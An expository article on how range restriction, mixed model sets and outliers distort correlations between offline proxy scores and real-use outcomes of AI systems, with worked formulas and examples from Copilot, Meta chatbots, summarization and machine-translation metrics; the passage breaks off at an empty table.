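# Range restriction and selection effects in the correlation between proxy scores and real outcomes of optimized AI systems

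## Proxy scores, real outcomes and the systems being compared

Range restriction is the narrowing of a set of scores when selection removes part of the population. A correlation depends on how widely the scores spread, so the correlation among those selected can differ considerably from the correlation in the full population. This is a long-standing problem in hiring and college admissions, where nobody observes how rejected applicants would have performed. Karl Pearson published a correction for it in 1903, according to the textbook chapter *Direct Selection*.

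Developers of AI systems are now in the employer's position. They score many versions of a model on inexpensive tests, keep the few that score best, and find out how a version performs in real use only if they kept it. They can therefore check whether the tests predict real performance only on the versions they kept. Depending on how those versions got into the comparison, selection can shrink the correlation between test scores and real performance, inflate it or reverse its sign.

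### Proxies and outcomes

A *proxy* is a score that is easy to obtain, such as a benchmark result or an internal evaluation, and that developers use in place of the thing they care about. The *outcome* is the result in real use that the proxy is meant to predict.

GitHub Copilot suggests edits to programmers as they type. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) describes five offline tests that provide proxy scores for candidate models. One of them, Simulation Tests, replays recorded editing sessions and scores each suggestion 0, 0.1 or 1, either by matching it to suggestions people had labelled or by asking a language model to judge it. The real outcomes come from A/B tests, which randomly assign users to the candidate or the current system. These tests measure how many suggestions each user accepts or dismisses, and how many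 accepted characters remain after thirty seconds or five minutes.

A second pair is a reward model's score, which predicts how people will react to a response, and their actual reaction. Users of Meta's chatbot can react to a reply with a heart, and do so for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts. For each of ten model versions, they averaged the reward model's scores for replies to the same 10,000 prompts. They compared these averages with the change in heart reactions when real users chatted with each version. The correlation was 0.95, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.

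For Copilot, the correlation between the Simulation Tests total and accepted suggestions was 0.25 in one phase of the project and 0.05 in the other. The total correlated much more strongly with dismissed suggestions (0.84 and 0.60), perhaps because models that make suggestions more often do better on the test and also annoy people more often. Meta's reward model was trained on the same event that served as the outcome, while the Simulation Tests total measures something broader. The two comparisons also included different kinds of systems, which came to be included in different ways. It would therefore be rash to conclude that Meta has a good proxy and Microsoft a bad one.

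Most benchmarks are never compared with real outcomes. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 expert reviewers examine 445 conference articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. The reviewers looked for evidence of *construct validity*, meaning that a score represents the phenomenon it is meant to measure. Predictive validity, the part of construct validity relevant here, is how well a score forecasts later performance. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity, and even an argument that the design better captured what users want could count. Only 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. None of these categories requires a correlation with outcomes in deployment, so the share of benchmarks that have one is presumably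 lower still. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) likewise argues that researchers rarely validate benchmarks against the deployment outcomes they are supposed to represent.

### A correlation across systems

In the scatter plot behind such a correlation, each point is one system, with its proxy score on the horizontal axis and its outcome on the vertical axis. If each point were instead one problem that a single model attempted, the plot would not show how well the proxy separates models, since a test can separate easy problems from hard ones very well and still fail to separate good models from better ones. In the Copilot plots, the vertical axis shows the candidate's percentage change relative to the system in production at the time, so a point can move because the comparison system changed.

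The *standard deviation* measures spread: it is the typical distance of a score from the average, or more exactly the square root of the average squared distance. *Pearson's correlation* uses it as a common yardstick. Express each system's proxy score and outcome as a number of standard deviations above or below the average (call these z-scores), multiply the two, and average the products over all *n* systems:

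$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{x,i}\, z_{y,i}$$

If systems that are high on one measure are usually high on the other, the products are mostly positive and *r* approaches 1. *Rank correlation* (Spearman's ρ) applies the same calculation to the systems' ranks. Gong and colleagues had only eight or ten points in each phase, and with so few, a single outlier can largely determine Pearson's *r*. Using ranks limits the outlier's effect but discards the size of the differences between systems. The Copilot figures above are rank correlations, and Meta's 0.95 is a Pearson correlation.

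The *regression slope* is the change in outcome for each one-unit increase in the proxy, along the best-fitting straight line. It equals *r* times the standard deviation of the outcome divided by that of the proxy. A developer can use the slope to estimate how much the outcome changes with an extra benchmark point, but needs the correlation to judge how far to trust the ordering, because two sets of points can have the same slope while one scatters far more widely around its line.

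*Reliability* is the share of the variance (the squared standard deviation) in measured scores that reflects real differences between systems rather than measurement noise. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of model training, points out that a model near 50% accuracy on a 36-question test has a margin of error of about ±16 percentage points. That is wider than almost every score gap between neighbouring checkpoints. With 500 questions, the margin falls to ±4.4 points.

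Suppose the real accuracies of a set of checkpoints have a standard deviation of 3 points. Noise on the 500-question test has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, so reliability is 9/(9 + 5), or 0.64. On the 36-question test, the noise is about 8.3 points and reliability drops to 0.11. Reliability would be somewhat higher if every checkpoint answered the same questions, because part of the sampling error would be common to all of them and cancel. Low reliability pulls a correlation towards zero even without selection. Outcomes are also measured with noise. In the trial of the final Copilot configuration, accepted suggestions rose by 4.43%, with a margin of ±7.41 points.

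### Checkpoints, variants and models from many developers

The word "system" can refer to a checkpoint, a variant of a model, or a separate model from another developer. Checkpoints are snapshots that a developer saves while training a single model. Variants start from the same base model and then receive different data, rewards or settings. Models from different developers may have little in common in size, data or method, and they usually differ much more in ability.

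The standard formulas for the uncertainty of a correlation assume that the data points are independent, but neighbouring checkpoints from the same training run are not. Only ten small updates separate the checkpoint at step 590 from the one at step 600. If the run developed a flaw at step 300, both checkpoints share it, along with its effects on proxy score and outcome. Plotting both therefore gives little more evidence than plotting one. Suppose 20 checkpoints come from four runs, five from each, and checkpoints of the same run correlate at 0.9 with one another on the proxy and also on the outcome. By the usual rough formula for clustered data, these 20 checkpoints provide about as much information on the correlation as five independent systems.

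*Signal and Noise* (2025) treats checkpoints as independent, but only to estimate how much benchmark scores jitter from one checkpoint to the next. This jitter appeared in the two runs behind the shipped Copilot models, where the number of passes on a 19-case test ranged from 14 to 19. But even if the jitter is independent, checkpoints from the same run share an underlying level, and a correlation across systems should measure differences in that level.

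Separate variants are better, though not fully independent either. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) compares which problems improved in different reinforcement-learning runs that start from the same base model. For one base model, the gains of an existing checkpoint had a correlation of 0.37 with the gains of a new run from another family, compared with 0.28 for the best predictor taken from the base model alone. For a second base model, the figures were 0.28 and 0.16. Different runs therefore fix some of the same problems, so a dozen variants of one base model count as more than one independent system but fewer than twelve.

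This problem is severe for the Copilot candidates because every second-phase candidate descends from the model that won the first phase. Gong and colleagues say that they did not control for this ancestry and that their significance tests assume independent experiments. Even under that favourable assumption, none of the correlations they display remained significant after they adjusted for the number of pairs tested.

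### How a system gets into the data

The *candidate population* is all the models, checkpoints or variants a developer could have kept, including the discarded ones. The *selected set* is the systems the developer kept, which are usually the only ones with measured outcomes.

In the later stages of the Copilot project, the team saved a checkpoint every 100 training steps and ran each on the 19-case test just mentioned, a collection of failures that testers had noticed before. Around promising checkpoints, they tested at finer intervals, such as every 10 steps. The checkpoints that remained went on to four larger benchmarks, then to internal use and human evaluation, and the best of those went to an A/B test. Over the whole project, 223 training runs and a larger number of checkpoint evaluations yielded 24 candidates for live trials. Twenty of these have full results. The team stopped the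 other four early, in most cases because interim results showed clear regressions, so the outcome partly determined which points appear in the plot.

Meta selected its social chat models in a similar way. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions, each chosen from a larger set of checkpoints that the team had scored offline. The first seven went only to internal testers. The team ran week-long public trials of the other eight, seven of which beat the baseline.

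Statisticians distinguish *direct selection*, in which the developer chooses which systems to keep by their proxy scores, from *indirect selection*, in which the choice depends on something else correlated with the proxy or the outcome, such as the opinions of colleagues who tried the model for a week. Real selection processes mix the two, so it is useful to reason from a case that involves only one.

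Suppose a developer has 200 candidate checkpoints and a proxy score for each. If the developer measured the outcome for all 200, the proxy scores, including their measurement noise, would correlate with the outcomes at 0.70. This is the true correlation. But live trials are expensive, so the developer measures outcomes only for the 20 checkpoints with the best scores. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that proxy scores and outcomes are both normally distributed, that they are linearly related with equal scatter all along the line, and that the checkpoints are independent, although real ones would not be.

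A proxy with a correlation of 0.70 is useful but far from perfect. A checkpoint one standard deviation above average on the proxy is, on average, 0.70 standard deviations above average on the outcome. Differences in the proxy account for 49% of the variance in outcomes (0.70 squared). If the developer draws two of the 200 checkpoints at random, the one with the higher score also has the better outcome about 75% of the time. The correlation is well below 0.70 among the 20 finalists, which all scored in the top tenth on the proxy, roughly 1.3 standard deviations or more above average.

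### Which population the question is about

That lower figure can be the right one, depending on what the developer wants to decide. To screen 200 checkpoints for a live trial, the developer needs the correlation across all 200. To decide whether to ship the highest-scoring of the 20 finalists, the developer needs the uncorrected correlation among those finalists.

*Direct Selection* finds a correlation of 0.66 between SAT and ACT scores among several hundred Americans who took both college admissions tests. Among those who scored above 1200 on the SAT, the correlation is 0.43. Both numbers are correct, the first for test-takers in general and the second for a college that admits nobody below 1200.

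Confusing the finalists with the full set of candidates can lead to two mistakes. A developer who sees a weak correlation among finalists may discard a test that works well as a screen. A strong correlation across all candidates may lead a developer to choose between finalists on a two-point lead, even though the test can barely tell them apart. The first mistake would be easy to make with the 19-case Copilot test, which correlated at only about 0.1 with retained characters among second-phase candidates. Those candidates had reached a live trial partly by doing well on the test, and the checkpoints that failed it have no outcomes, so the figure is little evidence of whether the screen works. Gong and colleagues keep the test for catching known failures, and the weak correlation is not a strong reason to drop it.

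Agreement between a proxy score and real outcomes depends on the mix of systems being compared, as well as on the selection cutoff. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) compares an offline engagement score with A/B tests of a Meta assistant. It measures agreement by F1, which combines the share of the score's predictions that were correct with the share of real effects that it correctly predicted. In the latest batch of experiments, the raw score reached an F1 of 63.0% when candidate and control belonged to the same capability tier, but 3.0% across tiers, where 31 of its 32 predictions were in the wrong direction. A composite score that included the tier as an input reached 66.7% within a tier and 97.1% across tiers. Any single figure for agreement with real use therefore depends on the proportion of cross-tier comparisons.

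The population of interest is often next year's candidates, which have no outcomes yet. Li and colleagues came closer than most to studying this population by freezing their composite and then applying it to later experiments. But they acknowledge that their results apply only to completed experiments, not to all candidates, most of which were never tested in an experiment.

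## How keeping only high scorers shrinks the correlation

When a developer keeps only the checkpoints with the highest proxy scores, the correlation between proxy and outcome falls, even though the proxy is as informative as before. In the running example, it falls from 0.70 across all 200 checkpoints to about 0.37 among the 20 finalists.

### What the cutoff removes and what it leaves

On a scatter plot of all 200 checkpoints, direct selection removes every point to the left of a vertical cutoff. A checkpoint's outcome doesn't affect whether it is kept, so among checkpoints with any particular score above the cutoff, outcomes have the same average and the same scatter as before. The best-fitting line through the points keeps its upward slope, and the points are scattered just as widely around it.

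Keeping only the finalists shortens the line to a small stretch at its right-hand end, and the expected outcome rises only a little across that stretch. The vertical scatter is now large compared with the rise, so the correlation is low.

The algebra follows the picture. Measure the proxy *x* and the outcome *y* from their averages, in standard deviations of the candidate population. Each then has a variance of 1, and the slope equals the true correlation, ρ. Every outcome can be split into two parts:

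$$y = \rho x + e$$

The residual *e* is the part of the outcome that the proxy does not predict, including any noise in measuring the outcome. Since *x* and *e* are uncorrelated, the variance of *y* is the sum of the variances of its two parts, so 1 = ρ² + Var(*e*) and the residual variance is 1 − ρ².

Let *u* be the standard deviation of the proxy in the selected set divided by its standard deviation in the candidate population. Selection cuts the variance of *x* from 1 to *u*² and leaves ρ and the residual variance alone, so the outcome's variance among the selected systems is ρ²*u*² + 1 − ρ². A correlation equals the slope times the standard deviation of the proxy, divided by that of the outcome. Among the selected systems it is therefore

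$$r = \frac{\rho u}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2+\rho^2u^2}}$$

With no restriction, *u* is 1 and the formula gives ρ. As *u* falls, the numerator falls in proportion, but the denominator falls more slowly because the residual variance doesn't change. Psychometricians solve the same equation for ρ to correct correlations in hiring data.

The formula assumes that, in the candidate population, the relation is a straight line and the scatter around it is equally wide everywhere. It does not require normally distributed scores. Real data satisfy these assumptions only roughly, but the college admissions example in *Direct Selection* comes close. Among test-takers with SAT scores above 1200, *u* is 0.51, so the formula reduces the full-sample correlation of 0.66 to 0.41, close to the actual 0.43 in that group.

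### How much shrinkage to expect

A developer who still has the proxy scores of the discarded checkpoints can calculate *u* directly. Someone who knows only the share kept has to assume a distribution. Suppose that proxy scores are normal, that the cutoff lies *c* standard deviations above the average, and that a share *p* survives. The survivors' average score, λ, equals the height of the standard normal curve at *c* divided by *p*, and

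$$u^2 = 1 + c\lambda - \lambda^2$$

For the top 10%, *c* is 1.28 and λ is 1.755, so *u*² is 0.169 and *u* is 0.41. The numerator of the correlation formula is 0.70 × 0.41, or 0.288. The denominator is the square root of 0.51 + 0.083, or 0.770. Dividing gives a correlation of 0.37.

Among the finalists, the proxy accounts for 14% of the variance in outcomes, down from 49%. If two finalists are picked at random, the one with the higher score has the better outcome about 61% of the time, down from 75%.

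The table below gives the expected correlation in the selected set for four values of the true correlation, using the same normal model.

| Share kept | *u* | ρ = 0.30 | ρ = 0.50 | ρ = 0.70 | ρ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Top 50% | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Top 25% | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Top 10% | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
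| Top 5% | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Top 1% | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.54 |

In an independent simulation, Sackett, Lievens and colleagues (2007, *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations*) generated 1,000 cases in which two measures correlated at 0.50, then removed the bottom half on one measure. The standard deviation of that measure fell to 0.60 and the correlation to 0.33, the same values as in the table.

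Discarding the worse half of the candidates lowers the correlation from 0.70 to 0.51, while tightening the cutoff from the top 10% to the top 1% lowers it by only 0.08. The upper tail of a normal distribution is fairly compact wherever one cuts it, so *u* falls slowly after the first large cut. If the proxy scores had a long upper tail, as in a pool with a few exceptional checkpoints, *u* would stay larger and the correlation would fall less.

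Strong correlations also hold up better than weak ones. In the top 10%, a true correlation of 0.90 keeps 72% of its size and a true correlation of 0.30 keeps 43%, which is barely more than *u* itself. Selection therefore exaggerates the relative gap between a good proxy and a mediocre one. A developer comparing two tests among finalists might see 0.65 and 0.23 and conclude that one is almost three times as good as the other, when the true figures are 0.90 and 0.50. (This assumes that each test had served as the filter for its own set of finalists.)

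The Copilot project had about nine training runs for every live-trial candidate. If the 19-case test alone had determined which runs went to live trials, a true correlation of 0.30 would have appeared as about 0.13, close to the 0.1 that Gong and colleagues found between that test and retained characters. But the test was not the only filter, and even with ten independent points, an observed correlation of 0.1 is compatible with a true value anywhere from roughly −0.6 to 0.7. The data therefore can neither confirm nor rule out range restriction as the explanation for the low correlation.

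### Why the sign survives

In the formula, *u* and the denominator are both positive, so *r* always has the same sign as ρ. Selection on the proxy alone can therefore shrink a correlation towards zero but cannot reverse its sign.

Keeping only systems with high proxy scores cannot make the correlation negative, even if the relation is curved, provided that the expected outcome never falls as the proxy score rises. Of any two selected systems, the one with the higher proxy score has an expected outcome at least as good as the other's, because the cutoff was applied without regard to outcomes. The correlation has the same sign as the average, over all such pairs, of the difference in proxy score times the difference in outcome, and that average cannot be negative. If the relation flattens at the top, the correlation among the selected systems can fall to zero.

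When a developer nonetheless finds a negative correlation among finalists, chance is the first explanation to consider. With 20 independent finalists and an expected correlation of 0.37, about 95% of sample correlations would fall between −0.1 and 0.7, and roughly one in twenty would be negative. The negative share would rise to roughly 15% if the developer tested only the top 10 of the 200, and to more than a quarter with only the top five. Range restriction makes sign errors more common because it moves the expected correlation closer to zero and leaves fewer data points.

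Published comparisons can be smaller still. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025) measures how well automatic scores reproduce human rankings of systems that work in Indian languages. It uses *Kendall's τ*, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In its system-level results, every score has a τ of 1.00, 0.33 or −0.33 on each task. A comparison of three systems can produce only those values and −1. If there were three systems, a score that ranked them at random would have a τ of 1.00 one time in six and −0.33 one time in three, so both the perfect and the negative values in those results would be weak evidence of how good a score is.

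A negative correlation can also be real, if outcomes get worse at high proxy scores. Suppose that outcomes in the running example improve with the proxy up to the finalists' cutoff and worsen at the same rate beyond it, perhaps because checkpoints with extreme scores make too many suggestions. The correlation would be about −0.37 among the 20 finalists but still about 0.60 across all 200 checkpoints, because 180 of them are in the range where outcomes improve with the proxy. A developer who looked only at the overall correlation would have little reason to suspect that the highest scorers were the wrong ones to ship.

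Third, the developer may have selected on something besides the proxy. If outcomes, or opinions related to them, influenced which systems were kept, the argument above no longer applies, and the correlation can change sign even when the relation between proxy and outcome is perfectly linear.

### Early evidence from text summarization

Researchers who build summarization systems faced this problem years before chatbot developers did. Most of their papers report an automatic metric rather than human ratings. One such metric is ROUGE, which counts the words or word sequences that a generated summary shares with one written by a person. A few groups have collected human ratings to test whether these metrics are reliable. The ratings measure the quality of the summaries, not their success in real use, but the statistical problem is the same.

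In *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) collected summaries of 100 news articles from 25 systems. Eleven were extractive systems, which copy sentences from the article, and 14 were abstractive systems, which write new ones. For each summary, four crowd workers marked which facts from a human-written reference it contained. The team correlated these ratings with eight automatic metrics, first for all systems and then for only the top *k*, for smaller and smaller *k*. They repeated the analysis on two older collections from a summarization competition, TAC-2008 and TAC-2009.

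Bhandari and colleagues chose the top *k* systems by human rating, so they selected on the outcome rather than the proxy. On TAC-2008 and on the combined set of 25, correlations fell as *k* shrank, and some turned negative when *k* was small. If the relation is linear, the formula still holds with the two variables exchanged, as *Direct Selection* points out, so the correlation should shrink here too but not change sign. The negative values at small *k* are probably due to chance or curvature. The drop therefore doesn't prove that metrics stop working for good systems, though it is often taken as proof. Developers couldn't select systems by human rating in advance, because that requires the outcomes the proxy is supposed to predict.

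Other results in the same study do not fit this pattern. ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of adjacent words, stayed highly correlated with human ratings among the abstractive systems for every value of *k*. Among the extractive systems, four of the eight metrics correlated better with human ratings as *k* shrank. On TAC-2009, ROUGE-2 had a negative correlation for every *k* below 50. Chance could easily produce such exceptions among 11 or 14 systems, and Bhandari and colleagues ran no significance tests on this analysis because they had so few points. Chance is a less plausible explanation for a negative correlation among more than 40 systems, where the relation was probably not a single straight line.

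All 25 newer systems had also passed an earlier selection, since they were published systems with leading or competitive results in a field that judged results mainly by ROUGE. The "full" correlation in this study therefore covers only systems that passed that selection. This may partly explain why one metric, MoverScore, correlated at only 0.05 with human ratings across the 11 extractive systems, but at 0.74 when the task was to compare different summaries of the same article.

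In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) surveyed recent papers and found that the average claimed improvement was about 0.5 points of ROUGE-1, the version of ROUGE that counts single words. To reflect the comparisons researchers actually make, they then calculated Kendall's τ using only pairs of systems whose ROUGE-1 scores differed by no more than that. They used human ratings of the 16 systems in SummEval and of the 25 systems that Bhandari's group had collected.

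Over all pairs, ROUGE-1 had a τ of 0.45 on SummEval and 0.73 on the other set. For the closest fifth of pairs, τ fell to 0.08 and 0.0. A τ of 0.08 means that the metric and the human raters agreed on about 54% of pairs, or about 13 of the 24 close pairs in SummEval. BERTScore, which compares words by their meaning in context, did better on SummEval, but its τ also fell, from 0.77 over all pairs to 0.42 for the closest fifth.

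Any imperfect proxy, not just ROUGE, will do badly on such a test. Under the normal model, a proxy with a true correlation of 0.90 puts two systems in the right order only about 56% of the time when their scores differ by a tenth of a standard deviation. In the set of 25, the systems fell into low, medium and high clusters about 5 ROUGE points apart, so a gap of half a point is tiny. Deutsch and colleagues filtered pairs by the gap between their scores, not by rank, so two poor systems could form a close pair as easily as two excellent ones. Their result is therefore no evidence that ROUGE works worse among high-scoring systems, but it does show that a half-point improvement, which researchers routinely reported as progress, is almost no help in predicting which system people would prefer.

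Noise in the human ratings makes the close pairs even harder to rank. When Deutsch and colleagues resampled the articles, two human rankings of the same systems agreed at a τ of only about 0.8 to 0.85, and the disagreements presumably concern systems of similar quality. They warn that there are few close pairs and may be too few human judgments to reach a conclusion. Even with all pairs included, the 95% confidence interval for ROUGE-2's correlation on SummEval ran from −0.09 to 0.84.

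### Metrics for strong translation systems

Newer metrics that use large language models as judges agree with people more often than ROUGE does, but it is less clear whether they also separate strong systems from one another. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, a review by Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025), reports that correlations weaken among the best systems and among systems of similar quality, and that metrics identify poor systems more easily than they separate medium from good ones. But those findings rest on measurements from 2017 and 2020, before the current generation of judges.

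The largest regular test of newer metrics is at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. The organizers collect machine translations, pay people to rate them, and check how closely automatic metrics match the ratings. The 2025 edition covered 16 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems for each. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that metrics based on strong language models ranked highest at telling which of two systems was better, but older metrics that compare a translation with a human reference did better at scoring individual passages.

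The first of these results is encouraging, but it does not establish that language-model judges can rank the very best systems. The organizers chose the roughly 20 systems partly by their automatic scores, which narrows the range of quality. They also gave some priority to small open-weight systems and tried to include both strong and weak systems, which widens the range again. To bring out differences between systems, human raters saw only the half of the inputs that the systems had translated most differently. A metric that performs well under these conditions may still have trouble ranking five excellent systems on ordinary text.

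Selection by automatic scores also makes metrics harder to compare. The cutoff reduces a metric's correlation more if the metric helped to choose the systems than if it measures something else. In the simulation by Sackett and colleagues, removing the bottom half on one of two measures reduced their correlation from 0.50 to 0.33. Removing the bottom half on a third measure, which correlated at 0.50 with each, reduced it only to 0.42. Other things being equal, the WMT comparison should therefore be somewhat unfair to the metrics most like those used for selection.

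How unfair a cutoff on one metric is depends on the language, because the less the other metrics agree with that one, the more of their range the cutoff leaves intact. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which presents the automatic ranking used to choose systems, also reports how closely different metrics' scores for the same paragraphs correlated. For translation from English into Bengali, the correlation reached 0.82 for one pair of metrics, while for Bhojpuri it was −0.01 for another pair. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, the organizers instead used a simpler measure of overlapping characters and words.

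*Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) agrees with the older findings, though it is a smaller study and compares single translations rather than systems. It examines 60 translations of texts by the ancient physician Galen. BERTScore had a Pearson correlation of 0.75 with expert ratings but a rank correlation of only 0.43, and the rank correlation was lower than the Pearson correlation for every metric tested. One likely reason is that a few very bad translations got low scores from both BERTScore and the experts, which would raise Pearson's *r* a great deal but have little effect on the ranking of the rest. If so, BERTScore is better at catching failures than at ordering competent translations.

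### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark on which most good systems score near the maximum also produces a narrow range of scores, but the cause is not range restriction, so the same formula doesn't apply. A ceiling keeps every system in the scatter plot but shifts the best ones to the left, so they pile up at the highest possible score, whereas selection removes systems without moving the remaining points.

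The pile of systems at the maximum score breaks both of the formula's assumptions. These systems differ in ability, so their outcomes vary more than those of systems that share a lower score. The test also understates their ability, so the average outcome jumps at the maximum and the relation is no longer a straight line.

Suppose the benchmark in the running example is so easy that the better half of the 200 checkpoints all get the maximum score. The standard deviation of the scores falls to 0.58 of its value on a harder test. The formula for direct selection with *u* at 0.58 gives a correlation of 0.50, but the actual correlation across all the checkpoints would be 0.60, and the slope would rise from 0.70 to 1.03. A developer who mistook the ceiling for selection and corrected for it would overestimate how strongly scores on a harder version of the test would correlate with real outcomes.

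A milder ceiling can be harder to notice. If only the best 10% reach the maximum score, the correlation across all 200 checkpoints is 0.69, almost the same as before. But those 20 checkpoints are the finalists, and because their scores are identical, the correlation among them is undefined and choosing by score means choosing at random. Without a ceiling, the correlation among them would have been 0.37. The overall correlation is therefore a poor way to detect saturation, and the number of systems tied at or near the top is more informative.

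In 2026, some checkpoints passed every case in the Copilot team's 19-case test. Checkpoints of widely different ability can get a perfect score on so short a test. If the cases are independent, a checkpoint that passes 90% of such cases in the long run would pass all 19 about 14% of the time. That figure rises to about 38% for a checkpoint that passes 95% of cases, and 83% for one that passes 99%. The test therefore cannot rank checkpoints that pass every case, though it can still catch known failures.

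More questions of the same difficulty would reduce the noise, but systems that answer nearly everything correctly would still score close together. Harder questions can separate them. WMT's organizers took this approach to translation in 2025, using a program that estimates difficulty to select the source texts (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets"). But harder questions also change what the proxy measures, so the developer has to check its correlation with real outcomes again. If users mostly bring easy requests, for example, a system's lead on difficult texts may matter little to them.

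## How mixed or unrepresentative sets of models inflate the correlation

Keeping only high scorers narrows the spread of proxy scores and lowers the correlation. But when scores in the studied set are more spread out than in the population the question is about, *u* exceeds 1 and the correlation usually rises. This effect, called *range enhancement*, can make a proxy look far more useful than it is for the choice a developer has to make.

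### Comparing only the best and the worst

Suppose the developer with 200 checkpoints can run only 40 live trials. To get a clear contrast, the developer tests the 20 checkpoints with the highest proxy scores and the 20 with the lowest. Under the normal model, the proxy's standard deviation among these 40 is 1.80 times that among all 200. With *u* at 1.80, the formula for direct selection gives a correlation of 0.87 among the 40, compared with 0.70 among all 200. A true correlation of 0.20 would rise to 0.35.

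The regression slope stays at 0.70, and if the relation is a straight line, testing the extremes is an efficient way to estimate it. But a reader who takes 0.87 as the correlation across all candidates will conclude that the proxy accounts for 76% of the variance in outcomes, when the true share is 49%. And because the middle of the plot is empty, the reader can't tell whether the line bends there.

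### Two model sizes in one plot

Mixing different groups of models can raise the correlation much further. Suppose a developer tests equal numbers of small and large models. Within each size, the proxy and the outcome both have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at only 0.20. On average, the large models are 3 standard deviations better on both.

Size alone now puts every model 1.5 above or below the overall average. That adds 1.5², or 2.25, to the variance of each measure. It adds the same amount to their covariance (the average product of the two deviations from the mean), because size moves both measures in the same direction. The pooled correlation is

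$$r = \frac{0.20 + 2.25}{1 + 2.25} = 0.75$$

Compared with models of one size, *u* is again 1.80, but the wider spread alone would have raised the correlation only to 0.35. The rest of the increase comes from a gap in outcomes that the proxy doesn't explain. The large models score 3 higher on the proxy, so the slope within each size implies that their outcomes should be 0.6 higher, but they are 3 higher. Something else about the large models improves their outcomes, and in the pooled data the proxy appears to predict that improvement.

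The pooled correlation of 0.75 is little help in choosing between models of the same size. It would still be 0.69 if the proxy were uncorrelated with the outcome within each size, and 0.63 if the within-size correlation were −0.20. When two models differ in size, the one with the higher proxy score has the better outcome about 97% of the time, but the developer could have guessed which one from their sizes. The higher scorer has the better outcome only 56% of the time when the sizes are the same. If the developer picks the top scorer from 20 models of one size, the pooled slope predicts an outcome about 1.4 standard deviations above that size's average, but the expected gain is 0.37 standard deviations.

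A pooled correlation can have the opposite sign to the correlation within each group, which is a case of *Simpson's paradox*. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes an artificial dataset, built to test language models, in which study hours and grades correlate at 0.63 overall but at about −0.96 within each group of students. Mixing groups can also lower agreement if the group with higher proxy scores has worse outcomes, as Li and colleagues found for Meta's raw engagement score across capability tiers.

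Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, may be an example of a proxy that works across model sizes but fails among models of the same size. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) examined models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters and found that lower perplexity strongly predicted better performance on 74 multiple-choice tasks. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) made 50 variants of a one-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned each on three kinds of task, and compared all 1,225 pairs. The variant with lower perplexity did better after fine-tuning in only 33% to 38% of pairs, depending on the task, which is below the 50% expected by chance.

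The two results are not directly comparable because the first study did not measure performance after fine-tuning. The 50 variants are also a mixed set, since Zeng and colleagues trained them with seven objectives, some of which reward a model for filling in missing passages instead of predicting the next word. If that kind of training worsens next-word perplexity but helps with fine-tuning, part of the negative relation comes from differences between objectives. A developer who has already chosen one objective might find a different relation.

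Part of the accuracy of better proxies also comes from easy comparisons. A classifier that Zeng and colleagues trained on five proxies picked the better model in roughly 75% of pairs. Its accuracy was close to chance on the 20% of pairs with the most similar outcomes and about 90% on the 20% with the most different outcomes. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) likewise found that small subsets of a benchmark agree with the full benchmark more often when the models differ more in performance.

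Comparisons between benchmarks often pool very different models. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, with open models ranging from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. Model rankings on capability benchmarks often correlated as strongly when the benchmarks targeted different concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, as when they targeted the same one. Desai and colleagues suggest that these benchmarks may not measure distinct concepts. That may be right, but such a wide range of model sizes could produce the same pattern even if the benchmarks did measure distinct concepts, because large models tend to be better than very small ones at both reasoning and knowledge.

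### One very weak system

A single bad system can do the work of a whole second group. Take ten systems among which the proxy and the outcome are uncorrelated, and add one that is *k* standard deviations worse than their average on both. Pearson's correlation across all 11 is then

$$r = \frac{k^2}{11 + k^2}$$

The correlation is 0.69 when *k* is 5 and 0.90 when *k* is 10, although the proxy still can't rank the other ten. The rank correlation would be 0.25 in both cases.

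The organizers of the 2019 WMT machine translation evaluation found that for seven of 18 language pairs, the correlation between automatic metrics and human ratings fell as they narrowed the comparison to the best systems. With only the best four left, it was near zero or negative. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) re-examined those results by computing the correlation for each group of four consecutive systems in the quality ranking. For German–English, BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a human translation, correlated perfectly with human ratings for the systems ranked second to fifth, but the correlation was −1 for the top four. Across language pairs, they found that the correlation did not consistently rise or fall with system quality, and they concluded that there were too few systems to tell whether metrics get worse for good ones.

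They considered outliers a more serious problem. The table shows how some correlations changed when they removed systems whose human ratings were far from the rest. ESIM is a trained neural metric, and YiSi-2 compares a translation with the source text instead of a human translation.

| Language pair | Systems, before and after | Metric | All systems | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
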